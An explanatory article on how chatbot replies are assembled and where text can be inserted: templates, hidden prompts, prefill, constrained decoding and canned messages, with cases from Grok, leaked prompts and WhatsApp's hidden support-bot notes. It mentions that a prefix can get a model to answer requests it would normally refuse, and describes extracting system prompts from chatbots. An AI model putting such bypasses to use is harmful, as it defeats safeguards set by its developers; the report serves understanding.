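# Telling inserted prefixes from learned habits in AI model outputs

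## How a chat reply is assembled and where text can be added

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Their replies often begin alike, and users ask why, and whether someone programmed the opening in. In the thread *You're absolutely right!* on the forum of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chatbot, one user reported that the chat always began its replies with that sentence, and found it alarming. One reply attributed this to how AI providers train their models. Another recommended Cursor's rules, standing instructions that the editor adds to the model's input, and a third user answered that rules could only limit the problem, however many were added.

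Fortune (2026) reported on a similar puzzle, in which Anthropic's chatbot Claude kept telling users to go to sleep. One user often got this advice at about 8:30 in the morning. Some users supposed that Anthropic had built the remark in to look after them, others that the company wanted to save computing power. Fortune considered both unlikely because Claude has no information about how much a person has been using it. That reasoning rules out little, since neither an instruction to recommend rest now and then nor a phrase learned in training would need usage data. It helps more to know where text can enter a reply, which requires following a reply from the start.

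### Tokens, probabilities and training

A language model works on numbers. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into tokens, often words or parts of words, and gives each its number in a fixed vocabulary. *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, gives the example of "tokenization", which splits into "token" and "ization", and says an English token averages three to four characters. Qwen's vocabulary holds 151,646 tokens. In the vocabulary of gpt-oss, a pair of downloadable models from OpenAI, the sentence "2 + 2 = 4." becomes eight tokens: 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13, where 17 is the digit 2 both times.

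Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score z for every token in the vocabulary. The software that runs the model turns these scores into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T), with the sum over all tokens j in the vocabulary.

It then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. T is the temperature, and at T = 1 the model's probabilities are unchanged. If only two tokens are possible, at 80% and 20%, a temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to about 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to about 67% and 33%. As T approaches zero, the probability of drawing the most likely token approaches 100%, so lowering the temperature makes a favoured opening more frequent without adding any text.

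A token's log-probability is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is 0 for a certain token, about −0.69 for a token with a 50% chance and about −4.6 for one with a 1% chance. The probability of a phrase is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the tokens before it, so the log-probabilities can simply be added. If the three tokens of an opening have probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99, their log-probabilities add up to about −0.17, which corresponds to a probability of about 85%. About 85 in 100 replies would then start with the same words even if no one had inserted them.

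The scores come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Meta's paper *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) divides the development of a language model into two main stages. In pretraining, developers convert a large body of text into tokens and train the model to predict the next one. This produces a base model, which will continue any text but has no consistent way of answering questions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on text laid out as conversations and on data about which replies people prefer. If those example replies tend to open with praise, or if people reward praise, the tendency can end up in the weights. A learned habit is a pattern in wording that comes from the weights and appears without any added text to prompt it.

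### One conversation as the model receives it

Post-training changes which continuations are likely, but the model still only continues a sequence of tokens. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that hosts most open models, calls this the critical insight for understanding chat models. Software therefore has to convert a conversation into a single sequence of tokens before the model can use it, and the chat template is the fixed format for doing so. The template marks structure, such as the start of a turn, with special tokens that are reserved for this purpose and don't occur in ordinary text.

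The conversation below combines pieces of OpenAI's examples and follows the harmony format, which OpenAI documents for gpt-oss. The table describes the special tokens in words. The model receives the whole conversation as one unbroken sequence.

| Part | Content, in order | What it is | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start marker, the word "system", marker for the end of the header | Role marker | Template |
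| 2 | "You are ChatGPT, a large language model trained by OpenAI.", then a knowledge cutoff, the current date, the level of reasoning effort and a list of channels; end marker | System message | Format set by OpenAI, filled in by software |
| 3 | Start marker, the word "developer", marker for the end of the header | Role marker | Template |
| 4 | "Use a friendly tone."; end marker | System prompt | Application builder |
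| 5 | Start marker, the word "user", marker for the end of the header | Role marker | Template |
| 6 | "What is 2 + 2?"; end marker | User's turn | User |
| 7 | Start marker, the word "assistant" | The marker that opens the assistant's turn; the input stops here | Template |
| 8 | Channel marker, the word "analysis", then a note that this is simple arithmetic; end marker | Reasoning | Model |
| 9 | Start marker, the word "assistant", channel marker, the word "final" | Header of the answer | Model |
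| 10 | "2 + 2 = 4."; stop marker | Visible answer | Model |

A system prompt is the instructions that a developer or operator places before the conversation, and most formats put it under the role "system". In harmony, however, the system prompt goes in the developer message, and the system message holds general information such as the date. OpenAI asks developers to leave the identity line in part 2 unchanged and put any other identity in part 4.

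Part 7 is short but has a large effect. Hugging Face warns that without tokens to open the assistant's turn, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. The model starts generating after part 7, and its first token in this example is a channel marker, well before any word the user will read. The visible opening comes after the reasoning in part 8 and depends on that reasoning and everything else before it in the sequence. In harmony, the model even writes the role word of its second message, although OpenAI (2024) had said in its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, that the application always sets the role.

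Other developers use other markers. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* puts the word "model" in the header for the assistant's turn, and the example conversation in Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation has two dates at the top of the system turn. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were built from the same base model but mark their turns differently. A provider can't swap one format for another, because post-training has tied the model's behaviour to particular markers. According to Hugging Face, such models perform drastically worse with the wrong markers.

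### Where wording can enter

There are six places on this route where someone can fix the wording of a reply or influence it.

| Place | Part of the example | Who controls it | What an ordinary user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Behind parts 8 to 10 | Model developer; for open models, anyone who trains them further | Only their effect |
| Template | 1, 3, 5, 7 and the fixed lines of 2 | Model developer writes it, hosting provider applies it | Nothing, unless the developer publishes it |
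| Hidden prompt | 2 and 4, and anything else added | Model developer, hosting provider or application builder | Nothing, unless someone discloses it |
| Start of the assistant's turn | Directly after 7 | Model developer through the template; application builder where the provider allows it | The words, if the application displays them, but not who wrote them |
| Choice of each token | 8 to 10 | Hosting provider or application builder | Sometimes a temperature setting |
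| Finished text | 10, on its way to the screen | Application builder or hosting provider | The result |

The user controls part 6 and, in some products, a box for standing instructions, such as Cursor's rules. The other roles can be filled by one firm or several. For ChatGPT, OpenAI is the model developer, the host and the application builder. When a start-up rents an open model from a cloud company and adds its own interface, all three parties can add text, and each may not know what the others have added.

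A model's habitual phrase exists only as a high probability in certain contexts, so even someone who downloads the weights won't find it written there. But templates are readable wherever a developer publishes them, and some contain plain English. The Qwen2 template, shown in Hugging Face's *Chat Templates*, a page for developers who train models, inserts "You are a helpful assistant." when a conversation has no system message. Qwen dropped default system messages with Qwen3. DeepSeek's notes on the format of its V4 models describe a longer insertion. At the maximum level of reasoning effort, the software puts a paragraph demanding thoroughness at the beginning of the input, before the system prompt. People who reach a model through a provider rarely see these lines. OpenAI tells developers who use gpt-oss through an outside service that they don't need to worry about the format, because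 the service handles it.

Both insertions are also hidden prompts, meaning instruction text in the input that the user neither wrote nor sees. A commercial chatbot's system prompt is usually one too. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to check which model a service is really running, reports that hosting providers routinely add system prompts and template text to a customer's request. This changes the wording of the output but not the model's weights. If an application builder sees an odd opening, an instruction from the host may therefore have caused it.

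An instruction's position also affects its priority. OpenAI explains in a description of its approach to the Model Spec that each instruction has an authority level, and that its models should follow the higher-level instruction when two conflict. For gpt-oss, system messages rank highest, followed by developer messages and then user messages. If a user asks the chatbot to drop an opening and it doesn't, a higher-ranking instruction may be overriding the request. The failure is poor evidence of such an instruction, though, because a strong habit can also persist after a user asks the model to stop.

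Text placed at the start of the assistant's turn, which developers call a prefill, differs from an instruction because it is already part of the reply when the model begins. Some templates include a short prefill. DeepSeek's adds a marker right after the one that opens the assistant's turn, either to begin a block of reasoning or to close it immediately so that the model goes straight to its answer. The template for Liquid AI's LFM3 models also begins every assistant turn with a reasoning marker. These markers are structural, but ordinary words can go in the same place if the host gives access to it. In the October 2024 thread *OpenAI Raw Prompting/Response Prefixing*, a developer wanted to start the model's reply with words about cake and let the model finish. Another forum member answered that OpenAI's chat interface did not support this for newer models.

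Whoever runs a model usually controls its choice of tokens through two settings, the temperature and top_p. Top_p limits the draw to the most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a given share. Model developers recommend values for these settings, but whoever runs the model can choose others. vLLM's *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a recipe for running that model on vLLM's serving software, lists 1.0 for both, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The same software can also block every token that a rule does not allow, which is called constrained decoding.

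Applications regularly remove text in the last stage, between the model and the screen. OpenAI advises developers not to show users the reasoning in part 8, and Google notes that applications usually hide the corresponding part of Gemma 4's output. An application can just as easily add text, by joining a stored greeting or warning to the reply or by showing a stored message instead. The model doesn't process this stored text during that reply, but the software may include it in the history that the model receives on the next turn.

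Of the six places, only the weights hold learned habits. Text can be inserted in the prompt, the template, the start of the turn and the finished text, while sampling settings change how often a habit shows. Whoever controls an inserted text can remove it without changing the weights, but a learned habit remains even when all the added text is gone.

Removing all added text is difficult, and the full removal test has to allow for that. If a developer sends Qwen2 a question without a system prompt, the template adds one. Removing the template as well would not give a fair comparison, since OpenAI warns that gpt-oss will not work correctly without the harmony format. In practice, the closest a developer can get to no added text is a bare template with only the role markers, the user's question and the marker that opens the assistant's turn.

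## Ways to force the first words of a reply

In a forced opening, software sets the first words or tokens of a reply, regardless of what the model would have chosen. Developers can produce one with a prefill, an opening built into the chat template, constrained decoding, or a canned message, which is stored text that software attaches to the model's output or shows in its place. The results can look identical on a screen, but only some affect the rest of the reply.

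| Mechanism | Does the model process the forced text? | Does the user see it? | Effect on the words that follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | Yes, as the start of its own turn | Only if the service returns it or the application adds it back | The model continues from it |
| Template opening | Yes, in the same position | Rarely, since most are markers that applications hide | The model continues from it, in every reply |
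| Constrained decoding | Yes, each token once the software has drawn it | Usually, as ordinary output; a tool call often stays hidden | The model continues from it, and the rule may restrict later tokens too |
| Canned message | No, not during that reply | Yes | None |

JSON, a text format for exchanging data between programs, is a good test case for all four methods. A JSON record is a list of named values between braces. Developers who ask a chatbot for JSON often get a friendly sentence first, which causes an error in a program that requires an opening brace, so they would like to force the first character to be "{".

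### Prefill

Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, a guide from the time of Claude 2.1, gives an example in which the user asks for the name, size, price and colour of a smart-home device from a product description. The developer then adds a message under the role "assistant" containing only an opening brace. The software leaves this turn open, when it would normally close it with an end marker and open a new one for the model. The input therefore ends at the brace, and the model's first token has to follow it. Huawei Cloud, which hosts open models, splits this operation into two settings, one that continues the final message and one that switches off the marker that would open a new turn.

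Let x be the input up to the start of the assistant's turn, c the opening and y the rest of the reply. When the model writes everything itself, the probability of the whole reply is

p(c, y | x) = p(c | x) · p(y | x, c).

With a prefill, the software supplies the opening c, so the first factor, p(c | x), drops out and the model samples the rest from p(y | x, c). The reply is certain to begin with c, however improbable c was under the model. If 1 in 200 replies would otherwise start with a brace, prefilling a brace makes every reply start with one. The rate returns to 1 in 200 on the next request without a prefill.

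The factor p(y | x, c) is the same whether the brace was prefilled or the model produced it, so the rest of the text gives limited evidence of which happened. In the one reply out of 200 where the model produces the brace without a prefill, the words after it follow the same distribution as after a prefill. There are two exceptions. First, the tokenizer may split a prefill into different tokens than the model would have produced. Many vocabularies have a single token for a brace followed by a quotation mark, so prefilling only the brace creates a less common token sequence. Second, a model that reasons before it answers would have written its reasoning before the brace, and a prefill can skip that step.

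A later edition of Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response* limits prefill to requests without extended thinking, the company's name for reasoning that the model writes before its answer. According to DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API*, however, a developer using the prefix feature, which is still in beta, can also supply the reasoning for the last assistant message. The reasoning behind an answer may then also contain words that the model did not choose.

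In Anthropic's smart-home example, the reply begins with the field "name" and ends with a closing brace. The opening brace is missing because the service returned only what the model had generated, so the text is not valid JSON until the developer puts the brace back. If an application skips this step, its users see one of the few visible signs of a prefill, a reply that starts mid-structure, or mid-sentence when the prefill is ordinary words.

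The French developer Mistral returns the forced words together with the continuation, so this sign doesn't appear. In its example, a user asks for the capital of France, the prefix is "The Capital of France is", and the reply is the complete sentence. The only hint is in the usage figures, which in Mistral's samples show 10 input tokens for the question without the prefix and 15 with it. But Mistral's tutorial *Prefix Use Cases* includes code that removes the prefix before display, so the user can't see words that the reply depends on.

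A few words at the start of a reply can change everything after them. In the tutorial's first example, the user writes "Hi there!" and the model says hello and offers to help. With the prefix "I'm kind", it continues "and new here, so please bear with me if I make any mistakes." The model produced a likely ending to a sentence someone else had started, without being told to be new or to apologise in advance. In Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, the user asks for Claude's favourite colour, and the prefill ends with "it would be green because". Claude then has to give reasons for the developer's choice, and a user who sees only the finished answer would probably take both the choice and the reasons for Claude's own.

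Prefill guarantees the opening of a reply but gives much less control over the rest. Mistral replaced a whole system prompt with a three-word prefix meaning "French Pirate Assistant:" and reports that this was enough to make the model reply as a French-speaking pirate. But with the prefix "Shakespeare:", the model sometimes wrote entire dialogues instead of one reply. Mistral therefore recommends using a prefix together with a system prompt. It also notes that a prefix can get a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

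### Template openings

When the opening is part of the template, the formula for prefill still applies, with the same c in every conversation. A template that ended with an opening brace would push every reply towards JSON, even the reply to a greeting. The model's developer normally writes the template and can train the model with the opening already in place. The opening is then text that appeared in training, which is often not the case for a prefill written by a customer.

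Most real template openings are markers for reasoning, like those of DeepSeek's V4 and Liquid AI's LFM3. R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek released in January 2025, normally wrote its reasoning between an opening and a closing tag. For some questions, though, it left the tags empty and went straight to the answer, and DeepSeek said in the model card that this could hurt performance. The company recommended forcing every output to begin with the opening tag and a line break, and later put the tag into the template. The tag doesn't compel the model to reason, but it makes reasoning by far the most likely continuation.

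Alibaba's Qwen3 models instead use the same position to prevent reasoning. If a developer switches reasoning off, the template inserts an opening tag, blank space and a closing tag immediately after the marker for the assistant's turn. The model then starts on the answer as if it had finished reasoning. An empty reasoning block can therefore be a learned behaviour, as in R1, or an insertion, as in Qwen3. The text is the same in both cases, so a reader needs the template, not just the transcript, to tell which it was.

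Like the brace, the opening tag can be missing from the output. Qwen's later models that always reason, released in July 2025, use a template that supplies this tag. Qwen's model card says it is therefore normal for the output to contain only the closing tag. Software that looks for a complete pair may then fail to recognise the reasoning and display it as part of the answer.

### Constrained decoding

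In constrained decoding, the model computes its probabilities as usual, the software discards all the tokens that a rule forbids, and it draws from the others in proportion to their original probabilities. If A is the set of allowed tokens, each token i in A gets the new probability

p′(i) = p(i) / Σ p(j), with the sum over all tokens j in A,

and every token outside A gets 0. Suppose the model gives "Here" a probability of 70%, "Sure" 25%, an opening brace 4% and an opening square bracket, which starts a JSON list, 1%. A rule that allows a record or a list leaves the brace at 80% and the bracket at 20%. If the rule allows only a record, the brace gets 100%. It joins the sequence, and the model computes the next token's probabilities exactly as it would after a prefill. The service returns the brace, since it counts as output.

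The rule doesn't affect the model's own probabilities unless the prompt also describes it. Anyone with access to the original probabilities, which ordinary users don't have, can see that the brace had a probability of 4% before the software applied the rule and that something else was more likely.

A prefill fixes only the opening of a reply, so a model that continues from a prefilled brace may still misname a field or add an explanation after the closing brace. DeepSeek's *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)* shows a way to prevent such trailing text. The developer prefills three backticks and the word "python", which conventionally open a block of code, and has the service stop as soon as the model writes another three backticks. Constrained decoding can check every token against a schema, a description of the permitted fields and their types. In *OpenAI structured outputs*, the programmer Simon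 Willison names two tools, jsonformer and llama.cpp's grammars, that made open models follow a schema by working directly on the choice of the next token. He presumes that OpenAI's structured outputs, introduced in 2024, use the same method.

A strict rule would also prevent a model from declining a request in plain words, so OpenAI lets the model refuse unsafe requests in a separate field, as described in *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API*. A reply that contains no refusal and was not cut short will reliably match the developer's schema.

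A token bias is a weaker form of control. The software adds a number b to one token's score before it converts the scores into probabilities, which at a temperature of 1 multiplies the token's odds by exp(b). A bias of 3 raises the brace's probability from 4% to about 46%, and a bias of 5 raises it to about 86%. A very large bias makes the token practically certain. But the bias usually applies throughout the reply, so a bias on the brace produces extra braces later. In *Can the API continue generation exactly after the last assistant message*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one researcher wanted to insert "GPT" whenever the model had just written "Chat", and concluded that this would take both a token bias and a way to continue a reply after changing it.

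Compulsory tool calls also fix how a reply begins. A tool is a program outside the model, such as a search engine, that the model can use by writing the tool's name and inputs in a set format. The application reads this text, runs the tool and returns the result to the model. When a developer makes a call compulsory, the model has to write one instead of answering in plain words. The inputs are usually a JSON record, so the model starts them with a brace, right after the tool's name. Willison defined a function that he had no intention of running, in order to collect the structured data that the model wrote for it. Users of such an application normally see a result built from the data, not the call itself.

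Some services have begun to withdraw this option. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* record that Claude Fable 5.1, launched on September 1, 2026, rejects requests that force a tool call. Opus 5.5 also rejects them, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. Developers can still enforce the format of any call the model makes, but to get a call they have to explain in the prompt when the tool applies.

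### Canned messages

If k is the stored text of a canned message, the user reads k followed by y. The model sampled y from p(y | x), which is not conditioned on k, so the rest of the reply can't respond to the stored words. It may repeat them, for instance by greeting the user a second time, or contradict them.

An application that adds an opening brace to the front of whatever the model wrote can produce invalid JSON. If the model wrote a complete record, the result starts with two braces. If the model began with "Here is the data", the result is a brace followed by an English sentence. Adding the brace works when a developer is restoring one that is missing after a prefill, because the model had already processed a brace and continued from it.

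An application can also replace the model's whole output with stored text. For example, it might answer every failed request with a JSON record that reads "unavailable". This reply opens with a brace and is valid JSON, but the model wrote none of it.

A reply most often has to be replaced when a safety check stops the request. Claude Opus 5.5 runs with classifiers, programs that screen requests for dangerous content. When a classifier declines a request, Anthropic gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping and names the policy area. The application builder must then handle the refusal, and can display a stored apology or have the service retry the request on another Claude model. If the request is retried, the opening reflects the other model's habits. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference for its current interface, lists error codes for policy violations and gives a content filter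 as one reason a response may be incomplete. These reports are separate from the model's text, but the model does write the refusals in OpenAI's structured outputs.

Anthropic's release notes describe a feature for business customers, introduced in August 2026 and still in beta, that holds each prompt until the customer's own security server allows or denies it. Any text the user sees after a denial cannot be a habit of the model, because the model never received the prompt.

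### Which services accept a prefill

Anthropic once presented prefill as a unique ability of Claude but has since withdrawn it from newer models. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, Claude 4.6 models, Claude Mythos Preview and later models no longer accept a prefill in the last assistant turn and return an error. The *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* confirms that the newest models keep this restriction. Models before 4.6, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, still accept a prefill, and developers can place invented assistant messages earlier in a conversation on every model.

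The change also affected people who had never heard of prefill. In June 2026, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, posted the error message "This model does not support assistant message prefill" in the forum thread *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*. The user couldn't tell whether the model's interface had changed or Antigravity was sending different requests. The error does show that Antigravity had sent a conversation that did not end with a user message, which a normal reply would not have revealed.

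Anthropic's stated reason is that models now follow instructions well enough to make most prefills unnecessary. It lists the common uses of prefills and a replacement for each.

| Former use of prefill | Anthropic's replacement |
|---|---|
| Forcing JSON or another fixed format | Structured outputs, or a plain request for the format with retries |
| Choosing one label from a list | A tool that accepts only the listed labels, or structured outputs |
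| Skipping an introductory phrase | An instruction in the system prompt; software removes any phrase that still appears |
| Avoiding an unnecessary refusal | A clear request in the user's message |
| Continuing an interrupted reply | A user message that quotes the end of the reply and asks for the rest |
| Repeating reminders in a long conversation | Reminders in the user's turn, or information supplied through tools |

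Structured outputs still guarantee a format. Most of the other replacements are instructions, which can change the probability of an opening but can't fix p(c | x) at 1 as a prefill does. Because current Claude models no longer accept prefills from customers, an application builder can't have used one to make every reply open with the same words. The words could still come from a hidden prompt, a canned message or a learned habit. Anthropic could also have inserted them, because the limit on what customers may send does not restrict its own software.

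OpenAI's interface still has no prefill option, and its list of settings doesn't include a token bias either. OpenAI describes assistant messages in the input as presumed to be the model's own earlier replies. In the OpenAI forum thread *Assistant prompt is ignored when generating completions*, a developer supplied "<" as the start of a GPT-4o reply, but the model began with its own "<". Another user explained that the service always adds an unseen assistant prompt, which marks the start of a new turn. The supplied "<" therefore belonged to a turn that had already ended. A user in the thread about continuing a reply reported that the model may continue the supplied text or repeat it, depending on the model and the context. A developer who tried the JSON example this way could end up with one brace in the history and a second in the new reply.

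Mistral and DeepSeek still offer prefill, Mistral through its prefix setting and DeepSeek as a beta feature that works with V4 Pro. Hosts of open models can offer it too, as Huawei Cloud does. People who run an open model on their own computers don't need a vendor's permission. They control the whole input sequence and can end it anywhere, so they can write the first words of the answer themselves, even with OpenAI's gpt-oss.

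## Hidden prompts and control tokens

A developer whose provider doesn't accept a prefill can still ask for a particular opening. Suppose a hidden prompt contains the line "Begin every reply with 'Certainly'." The model now computes its probabilities from an input that includes this line, but the software fixes none of the words in the reply. If h is the hidden prompt and x the rest of the input, the probability of a reply that opens with c and continues with y is

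p(c, y | x, h) = p(c | x, h) · p(y | x, h, c).

Prefilling "Certainly" would remove the first factor, whereas the instruction only raises it. If the word would open 5% of replies without the instruction and opens 97% with it, 3% still begin some other way. The instruction has raised the word's odds from 1:19 to about 32:1, as a token bias of 6.4 would. Unlike a token bias, which is fixed, an instruction has an effect that depends on the conversation. The same instruction might produce "Certainly" almost every time after a request for a recipe and less than half the time after a message about a death in the family.

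Other parts of the input can also override an instruction to open with "Certainly". The user may have asked for answers without pleasantries, an instruction with more authority may require a different opening, or the model may refuse the request and start with an apology. A prefilled "Certainly" would appear at the start of all these replies, including the refusal.

A word that opens every reply may not be forced. If "Certainly" has a probability of 97%, a top_p of 0.95 excludes every other token, so the word appears every time. A temperature near zero has much the same effect. Where a service provides log-probabilities, a value near zero means the model itself favoured the word, but either a learned habit or an instruction can produce that value.

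The hidden prompt also appears in the second factor because it stays in the input while the model writes the rest of the response. A model with this instruction may keep an obliging tone throughout, or use "Certainly" again three paragraphs later.

### Forms of added text

The system prompt is the usual place for such instructions. Derek Willis, who collects political fundraising emails, tests how well models can name the committee behind each of 1,000 messages. Willison reported that Willis's system prompt asks for a JSON object with particular keys. This makes the response very likely to start with an opening brace, but a model could still write a friendly sentence first.

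Other lines set a persona. In November 2025 Anthropic added a passage about needlessly rude people to the prompts of Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Willison quoted its statement that Claude "doesn't need to apologize". The passage doesn't supply opening words for replies, but it probably makes Claude less likely to open with "I'm sorry" after an insult. A product can also keep several personas and insert the one the user picks into the prompt. *System Prompts Leaks*, an archive of prompts extracted from chatbots, lists personality variations for xAI's Grok 4.2.

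Software can also insert text in the middle of a conversation, like the reminders that Anthropic recommends putting in the user's turn. The user sees only the question she typed, while the model also receives the reminder. If replies start to open differently after the twentieth message, the cause may be a reminder added at that point, even though the model and system prompt haven't changed.

Control values are shorter and work more like settings. In OpenAI's harmony format for gpt-oss, the system message contains a line such as "Reasoning: high", with low and medium as the other levels. The model receives this line as ordinary tokens. The line has an effect because OpenAI trained the models to adjust the length of their reasoning to it, and a model without that training might treat it as a stray heading. The system message also lists three channels: analysis, commentary and final. The model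 starts each message with one of these labels, and the application uses the label to decide what to display. The commentary channel is mainly for tool calls.

The effort line and the channel list don't supply words for the visible answer, but both can change how it opens. After long reasoning, the model may open with a result that it would otherwise have worked towards on screen. Developers implement similar controls in different ways. DeepSeek uses an ordinary hidden prompt, a paragraph demanding thoroughness, whereas Qwen3 uses a forced opening, an empty reasoning block. A user who moves a "thinking" switch in an app can't tell which method the software uses.

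### Prompts that developers publish

Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude chat apps, in an archive that goes back to the Claude 3 models. In *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts*, Copes counted about 114 words for Claude Haiku 3 in July 2024, 1,706 for Opus 4 in May 2025 and 3,678 for Opus 4.7 in April 2026. The prompt for Opus 5, from July 2026, is shorter, at about 3,227 words. Much of this text has little to do with style. In a July 2026 comparison of providers, AI World found around 2,500 words on safety restrictions and user wellbeing in the prompt for Claude Fable 5.

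Most large developers publish less. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), part of an assessment of AI companies, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta provided no transparency about the system prompts of their frontier systems. It credited xAI with regularly releasing Grok's prompts on GitHub. The prompts there cover xAI's chat assistant and the Grok account on X. In April 2026 Willison nevertheless called Anthropic the only major AI lab to publish the prompts of its chat products. In 2025 he had found a gap in xAI's record, described below.

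The developer of an open model often can't say what system prompt it runs with. An earlier edition of the Future of Life Institute assessment noted that whoever hosts Zhipu AI's downloadable models chooses the system prompt, and that Zhipu does not disclose the prompt it uses in its own service.

RC Trust's *Understanding the secret commands behind AI* (2026) summarises research by Anna Neumann, Yulu Pi and Jat Singh, who analysed 1,309 real system prompts and studied users' views. Of their participants, 89% wanted more transparency about these prompts and 79% wanted some control over them.

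### Leaked prompts

Much of what outsiders know about the other companies' prompts comes from leaks. Kevin Schaul's *See the hidden rules behind AI. Then use them to rewrite this article.* (Washington Post, May 2026) drew on prompts that Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist from Iceland, had persuaded popular chatbots to reveal. According to in.gr's *Οδηγίες συστήματος*, a Greek account of the report, the prompts ran from 2,300 to 27,000 words. ChatGPT's prompt banned certain stock phrases, which translate back from the Greek as "If you want", "If you mean" and "The short answer".

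A ban like this is a reason to be careful about inferring from a prompt why a model uses a phrase. A company has little reason to forbid a phrase that its model rarely uses, so the ban suggests that ChatGPT had been producing these phrases without being asked to. If a reply still opens with "The short answer", the most likely explanation is a learned habit that the instruction failed to suppress.

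A prompt extracted by conversation can be inaccurate, because the model generates its account of the prompt in the same way as any other text and can leave lines out, paraphrase them or make them up. Some prompts also tell the model not to reveal its instructions. Anand's *Here are the common elements across system prompts from major LLM chatbots* lists such a rule for three of the five chatbots he compared. If several fresh conversations produce the same long text, the model is less likely to have invented it, but it may still have left out the same lines each time. A match with a text from the developer is better evidence. This evidence exists for the best-known odd rule, a ban on needless talk of goblins in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which Willison quoted from the tool's own base instructions.

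Billions Network's *The instructions behind the machine*, a company's analysis of about 250 files from Johnson's archive, puts the leaked prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's app at about 33,800 words, roughly nine times the length of the published prompt for Opus 4.7. The models differ, and Anthropic has not confirmed the leaked file, but tool descriptions plausibly account for most of the gap. The leaked file contains them in full, and Willison had observed in 2025 that Anthropic's published version left them out. These descriptions can also affect the model's wording, because they may specify how it should introduce or cite what a tool returns.

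In *Claude's System Prompt*, Breunig (2025) found many hotfixes in an extracted Claude prompt, small rules that seemed to address particular faults. He wondered how Anthropic kept track of them and whether it ever rewrote the prompt from scratch. Such a prompt can change between two conversations on the same day, so anyone using a leaked copy to explain a reply needs to know the copy's date.

### Grok's prompt in 2025

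In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok told users that its creators had instructed it to accept claims of a "white genocide" as real. xAI attributed the incident to an employee's unauthorised change to the prompt and reversed it. Grok had also given the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the altered text. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* advised against relying on that text because chatbots invent things, even though xAI had essentially confirmed that someone had changed the prompt. Grok was therefore right that an instruction existed, but its version of the wording remained unverified.

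In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks on X and invoked Hitler. xAI had updated Grok's public prompt over the July 4 weekend, and reporters looked there first for a cause. Fortune (2025) quoted one line about treating media viewpoints as biased and another that told Grok not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if it could substantiate them. Lucas Hansen of the nonprofit CivAI told Fortune that a company can change a chatbot's behaviour quickly by editing its prompt, without fully updating the model. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, also reported the new "politically incorrect" line, but added that Grok's training and the material it gathers had probably contributed.

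xAI later blamed a different line. It began "You tell it like it is" and went on to declare that Grok was not afraid of offending politically correct people. xAI removed it, but Willison searched the history of the published prompts and could not find it there. Anyone who had relied on the public record would have missed the sentence that xAI itself held responsible. The company kept a version of the line that reporters had suspected. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect statements, provided that empirical evidence supported them.

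xAI's account is the best evidence for the cause because the company could see the full prompt and run Grok with and without the line. It is still the account of an interested party. A prompt edit is also a more convenient explanation than a fault in training, since a company can delete a line within minutes.

### WhatsApp's notes for its support chatbot

A clearer case of hidden instructions became public in October 2026. *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026) describes how Saltman's company, Redact, read all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre and found 102 blocks of text on 80 of them that browsers did not display. Most were harmless. Clubic's *WhatsApp masquait dans ses pages d'aide des instructions* gives examples such as explaining a term or referring the user to another page.

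Two notes were more restrictive. On the page about deleting an account, a note for cases where people had lost their phone or number gave the waiting periods before automatic deletion, followed by the instruction "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." On the page about reporting and blocking, a note instructed the chatbot to avoid all reference to privacy laws whenever a user mentioned a lawyer, a court or legal action, even if the user had brought those laws up. WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe informs people of their right to complain to a regulator.

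Redact sells a service for deleting personal data, so it gains from stories like this one, but other evidence supports its report. The Internet Archive's copy of the deletion page from October 9 includes the note, and according to RBC-Ukraine's *Скандальный слив кода*, journalists checked archived copies from that date. WhatsApp told Wired that the notes were instructions for its support chatbot, that a bug had exposed them, and that it did not want the chatbot to give legal advice. By October 18 all 102 blocks were gone from the pages. The archived text and the company's acknowledgement make these instructions much better confirmed than most leaked prompts. According to Infobae's *Un fallo expuso instrucciones secretas del chatbot de WhatsApp* (2026), WhatsApp's spokesman did not say how long the instructions had been visible or whether other companies' chatbots had read them.

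The notes also show how difficult it is to detect a hidden prompt from a chatbot's replies. If a line prohibits certain advice, the replies omit it, and the user may not have known to expect it. Other lines could produce noticeable repetition. The note on legal matters ends by recommending "a qualified legal professional", and a chatbot that received it would probably use nearly the same words with every user who mentioned a lawyer. Those users might mistake the sentence for a stored message or a cautious habit from training. A test with ordinary questions would miss the sentence because it would appear only when someone mentioned the law.

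### What a published prompt leaves open

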